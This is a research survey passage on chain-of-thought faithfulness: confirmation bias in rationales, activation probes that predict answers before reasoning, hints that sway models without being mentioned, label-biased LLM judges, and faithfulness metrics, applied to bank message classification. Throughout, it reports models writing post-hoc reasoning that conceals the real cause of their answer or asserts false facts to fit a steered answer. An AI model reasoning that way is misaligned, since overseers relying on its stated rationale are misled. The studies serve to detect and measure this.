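Wan and colleagues estimated a model's initial belief by having it answer multiple-choice questions directly and recording the probability of each option. They measured the strength of the belief by its entropy, which runs from 0, when one option has all the probability, to 1, when the options are equally likely. With two labels, a 95–5 split has an entropy of 0.29 and a 70–30 split has 0.88.

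The model then wrote its reasoning and answered again. It can make an error at either stage of the earlier sum over rationales, when it writes its reasoning or when it uses that reasoning to answer. To tell the two kinds of error apart, Wan and colleagues asked four stronger models which answer the reasoning supported and took the majority answer. The model had gone wrong in writing its reasoning if the reasoning supported a wrong answer, and in using it if the model gave a different answer from the one the reasoning supported.

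Their most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA. When the model's belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning that mostly explained one answer and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support the answer the model had favored from the start. In the second stage, the final answer depended less on how relevant and explicit the reasoning was when the model was confident.

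Some of this is reasonable, since a model that starts out 95 percent confident in an answer should usually keep it. Wan and colleagues also ran a better test, in which models read each other's reasoning. They chose questions where Mistral's reasoning supported an answer that OLMo2-7B had not favored, and counted how often OLMo2 adopted that answer. On CommonsenseQA, OLMo2 adopted it 78 percent of the time when its own belief was weak and 50 percent when its belief was strong. With the roles reversed, the figures were 83 and 51 percent. These scores count agreement with the borrowed reasoning whether or not it was right, so resisting it was not always a mistake.

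Reasoning helped with some types of questions much more than others. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model gained by reasoning first.

| Questions | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | −2.1 | +3.7 | +14.3 |
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | +0.2 | +6.7 | +10.1 |
| Practical tasks (PIQA) | −0.8 | +3.6 | +4.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions about facts (StrategyQA) | +3.5 | +2.6 | +3.5 |
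| The same, with the needed facts supplied | +7.4 | +5.7 | +2.6 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | +12.6 | +18.9 | +28.4 |

All three models gained most on algebra. Wan and colleagues argue that confirmation bias can have more effect on questions that require interpretation and unstated knowledge, and they rank CommonsenseQA as the most vulnerable dataset. They write that Mistral's gains strictly follow their ranking, although PIQA is slightly out of place. OLMo2's large gain on CommonsenseQA doesn't fit the ranking at all. They attribute this gain to the model's weaker initial beliefs, which made its answers depend more on the reasoning.

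Sorting customer messages is more like CommonsenseQA than algebra, so reasoning may add little when a model is already confident. Confusable labels should make the model less confident more often, and its reasoning can then correct a wrong label or replace a correct one.

A template for discriminative rationales would make a confident model write the counter-argument it tends to leave out, but it is less clear that the model would use it. Wan and colleagues compared rationales that explicitly rejected other options with rationales that did not, in six groups. Models followed the rationales with rejections less often in four groups, and the differences across all six ranged from −3.8 to +1.7 points. Explicitly stating a conclusion made a difference of 10 to 18 points. However, the models chose when to reject an option, and Mistral did so more often when it was unsure, so the comparison partly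 reflects which questions got rationales with rejections.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

The answer a model gives without reasoning is only indirect evidence of what it has already chosen when it is about to reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) examines the model's internal state at that point. The study uses four tasks with two labels each, such as judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, which makes it closer to text classification than most.

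Cox and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, immediately before it began to reason. They averaged the activations for training examples that ended in "yes" and for those that ended in "no", then subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. They used the difference as a probe to predict the model's answer. The more closely a new example's activations matched the direction of this difference, the more likely the model was to eventually answer "yes".

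They evaluated the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for the two largest models.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B: accuracy without and with reasoning, % | AUC | Qwen 2.5 7B: accuracy without and with reasoning, % | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4, 87.8 | 0.999 | 75.2, 87.0 | 1.000 |
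| Judging social behavior | 89.8, 88.6 | 0.996 | 87.0, 86.4 | 0.998 |
| Judging sports sentences | 77.8, 89.0 | 0.956 | 79.6, 87.0 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4, 89.6 | 0.878 | 78.4, 88.6 | 0.778 |

The probe scored 0.999 on the anachronism questions, so it predicted nearly all of Gemma's mistakes as well as its correct answers before Gemma started reasoning. Gemma got about 88 percent of these questions right, so a probe that had only found the correct answers would have scored about 0.88. Prediction was worst on logical deduction, where Gemma gained most from reasoning, presumably because it worked out more of the answer as it wrote. Qwen's result on anachronisms is harder to explain because the probe predicted its answers perfectly even though reasoning raised its accuracy by 12 points. The worked examples in the two prompts differed, which may have changed Qwen's answer before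 it started reasoning.

Contrary reasoning can still change an early answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20 percent of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models seldom needed their own reasoning to reach their answers. When they replaced it with mistaken reasoning for the opposite answer, more than half of the answers on the anachronism task changed in every model.

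Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. The model then wrote reasoning to support the new answer. In one case it stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases it stated true facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow. Because the push continued throughout the writing, these results do not prove that the state before the reasoning caused the answer. In a reasoning model that they tested separately, pushing in either direction rarely changed the answer.

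A discriminative rationale could fail in both ways. It could make a false claim about the message, which would be fairly easy to catch if the model has to quote its evidence. Its conclusion could also fail to follow from its argument. This would resemble Balepur and colleagues' misaligned rationales, where the argument supports one option but the model chooses another.

Probe results need careful interpretation when a text names two labels. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) warn in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe may pick up the name a model is about to write, whether or not it is the model's final answer. In their puzzles, which had several named candidates, a probe trained to predict the next name was right 96.6 percent of the time just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate. At that point, a probe trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the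 time, compared with 18.6 percent for guessing. The final answer became easy to decode only one token before the model wrote it in its conclusion.

The same researchers found the final answer easier to read than the next name when they used a different model, task and kind of probe, so the problem does not always arise. It could easily arise with the template for discriminative rationales, because the model names the rival label before the final one. A probe placed just before the rival's name might identify card_delivery_estimate as the model's choice when the model is about to argue against it.

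Difficulty may also explain why the timing differed between the puzzles and Cox and colleagues' tasks. Without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on the puzzles, and a model is unlikely to choose early if it cannot yet tell which answer is right. An early choice is more likely with the bank message, which a model can probably label without reasoning first.

### Detecting the influence of a hint

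A bank's system might give the model a customer's message along with a category the customer picked from a menu. If the model copies that category and then argues only from the wording of the message, its rationale leaves out the real reason for its choice. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied this kind of influence by planting hints in multiple-choice questions.

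Mirtaheri and Belkin asked three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each question without a hint, and then again with a hint toward each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given already, or a tag in the prompt's formatting. They called a model's reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and called the response aligned if the model gave that option both with and without the hint. These two cases are hard to tell apart from the text, because both end in the hinted option and the reasoning may never mention the hint. For the expert and formatting hints, they excluded responses that mentioned it.

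They trained probes to separate motivated from aligned responses and compared them with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. GPT-5-nano read the question, hint, reasoning and answer, and judged whether the tested model would have answered differently without the hint. Probes using activations from after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano for all three tested models, though by a smaller margin for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes using activations from before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full text.

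A system for stopping motivated reasoning in advance would also have to recognize cases where the model was going to ignore the hint. The early probes had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82 on that task. This is clearly better than chance, but at 0.65 a probe scores a motivated case above a non-motivated one only about two times in three.

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on thousands of examples with the same kinds of hint, while GPT-5-nano had only instructions. A stronger model, or one trained on the same examples, might do better. Still, the result shows that these models' activations held information about the hint's influence that GPT-5-nano could not find in their reasoning.

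Mirtaheri and Belkin used another probe to recover which option the hint had named. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset, the probe's accuracy was 99 percent at the start of the reasoning, fell in the middle to near the 25 percent expected from guessing, and rose to 95 percent near the end. Part of the late rise could reflect the answer the model was about to write, which was often the hinted one. But they report that the probe was also accurate at the end when the model did not follow the hint.

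The same design would suit discriminative rationales. An experimenter could plant a hint toward the rival label and count how often the model switches to it with each form of rationale. The discriminative form would make the model discuss the hinted label openly, but a model that already leans toward the hint could argue against the correct label instead.

### Locking the evidence before the verdict

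*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) comes closest to testing whether requiring a model to argue in a set order reduces rationalization. The study used models as judges to compare two summaries of a document, much as a classifier compares two labels for a message.

In the main experiments, both summaries came from the same language model and had nearly the same content. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Tapwal and colleagues then added labels that credited summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older method that copies sentences from the document. In other conditions, they swapped the labels, used badges that carried no information, or showed the swapped labels and then the original ones. The summaries stayed the same, so a judge that relied on them should not have changed its verdict.

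Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged 1,000 pairs under three sets of instructions. One asked for a verdict and a short explanation. Another added four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, called proof before preference, worked as follows:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary for each criterion and quotes the words that support them. It gives no verdict yet.
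2. The procedure locks the notes, so the judge can't revise them.
3. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
4. The summary with the higher total wins, and the judge justifies the result by referring to the notes.

The table pools the verdicts of all five judges, in percent. The last two columns leave out ties.

| Instructions | Ties, no labels | Ties, with labels | Chose summary 1, no labels | Chose summary 1, with labels |
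|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation | 0 | 0 | 51 | 92 |
| Verdict using four criteria | 76 | 14 | 61 | 92 |
| Proof before preference | 89 | 89 | 51 | 52 |

Adding the labels had a large effect on the judges under the first two sets of instructions and almost none under proof before preference. Showing swapped labels and then the original ones gave a similar result. Judges changed their verdicts 75 to 85 percent of the time under the first two sets of instructions and 5 to 22 percent under proof before preference.

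A judge that calls nearly everything a tie will look stable whatever the labels are. Ties were usually the right verdict here, and the few other verdicts also stayed evenly split, so the improvement is probably real for pairs like these. It is unclear whether a judge with locked notes still detects when one summary is better. In a separate comparison, judges almost always chose the language model's summaries over those from the older methods, but Tapwal and colleagues do not break that result down by instructions. A classifier usually has to choose one label, so it could not gain stability by calling ties.

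What influenced the judges' verdicts is also unclear. With the labels swapped, judges that gave a direct verdict still chose summary 1 in 86 percent of cases, so they were not simply favoring the summary credited to a language model. The paper's main text describes this result as the judges ignoring a misleading label, but its appendix describes it as the judges following one. Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B chose summary 1 every time with either set of labels, yet changed their verdicts 76 and 82 percent of the time when the labels changed partway through. Perhaps they treated the new labels as evidence that their first verdict was wrong.

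The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the lock. The printed format for judging by criteria puts the verdict before the explanation, so those judges did not have to write their evidence first. Proof before preference differs from it in the order, the quotations, the numerical scores and the lock, and any of these could account for the result. Listing criteria without the other steps sometimes increased the effect of padding. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, the share of verdicts in its favor rose by 4 to 11 points with direct verdicts, by 9 to 14 with criteria, and by no more than 2 with proof before preference. They give no confidence intervals for these figures.

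The plain template for discriminative rationales does not follow this procedure, because it has the model name a rival label before arguing. A closer match would have the model quote the words relevant to each shortlisted label, then score the labels without changing the quotations. Ordinary code would pick the label with the highest score. Somov and colleagues' results support this last step, since models followed their own forms much more closely when a program worked out the decision. The model could still select its quotations unfairly. Tapwal and colleagues' printed prompt shows the judge the labels while it writes its notes, which could affect what it writes, and a customer's menu choice could affect a classifier's notes in the same way.

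### What a faithfulness score counts

Some researchers measure faithfulness by checking whether a model's reasoning mentions using a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 questions with hints toward wrong answers. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scores those cases in three ways. The table gives the percentage each method counted as faithful.

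| Method | All cases | Hint from a person, such as a professor |
|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 74.4 | 96.8 |
| The same, then a vote by three models on the rest | 82.6 | 97.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 69.7 | 53.9 |

The two methods that use language models differ by 12.9 points overall and by 43.4 points for hints from a person. The phrase search results are less certain, because the rates for the separate kinds of hint average 82 percent, while the reported overall rate is 74.4 percent.

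The methods disagree because they count different things. In Young's example, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that careful analysis also leads to B. A phrase search counts this as faithful because the model mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 counts it as unfaithful because the model does not give the professor's opinion as a reason for its answer. Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter reading seems closer to faithfulness here, because in every case the model changed its answer after seeing the hint, yet this text presents the answer as the model's own conclusion.

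The method also affects which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 when the three models voted and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 judged, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Rastogi's inserted-fact test avoids this ambiguity because it counts changes in the model's choice, so nobody has to interpret the reasoning.

A discriminative rationale could score higher on a phrase search without being more faithful. It has more fields than a supporting rationale and covers more of the prompt, so it is more likely to mention the hint somewhere.

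A reasoning model that fills in the template in its final response has already done its reasoning and may have already chosen the label, so the order of the fields is weak evidence of whether the choice came before the argument. A reader who sees only the fields could also miss a reason that the model stated earlier. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6 percent of their final responses.

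### Faithful explanations as worked examples

Explanations that faithfully describe what decides an answer might be better examples for a model to learn from. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* with four models and six datasets. Each prompt contained six questions with answers and explanations, and the researchers chose the explanations either at random or by faithfulness score.

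They used two measures of faithfulness. For the first, they edited an explanation so that it supported a different answer, and counted the original as faithful if the model then gave that answer. The second was the average of three checks, one of which was similar to this editing test. The two measures gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations.

That figure partly depends on the researchers' cutoff, since they counted only the top quarter of explanations on the averaged measure as faithful. If three-quarters counted as faithful on the single-edit measure, the two measures would disagree on half of all explanations even if they ranked them in the same order. The choice of measure still affected accuracy. The table shows the change, in points, compared with choosing explanations at random.

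| Explanations in the prompt | Five classification-style datasets | GSM8K arithmetic | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most faithful, averaged checks | −0.3 | +7.3 | +1.0 |
| Most faithful, single edit | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Least faithful, averaged checks | −3.2 | −4.8 | −3.5 |
| Least faithful, single edit | +2.8 | −38.3 | −4.1 |

Choosing the most faithful explanations raised accuracy by only about one point on average. With the averaged checks, the whole gain came from arithmetic, and mostly from one model, Llama-3.3-70B. On the classification-style datasets, the explanations that scored lowest for faithfulness on the single-edit measure helped more than those that scored highest. The 3.2-point loss in the third row came almost entirely from one model on one dataset. These results give little reason to expect that selecting for faithfulness will improve a classifier.

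These results also provide little evidence about faithfulness in the strict sense. Dhaini and colleagues chose questions that each model had answered wrongly, then had it explain the correct answer, so the rationales were post hoc, as in reverse chain-of-thought generation. The single-edit measure records how readily a model follows an edited explanation. A discriminative rationale might score well simply because it names both labels and is easy to reverse. It could still be a useful example if it points out a real difference between the labels, even though it doesn't describe a decision the model made.
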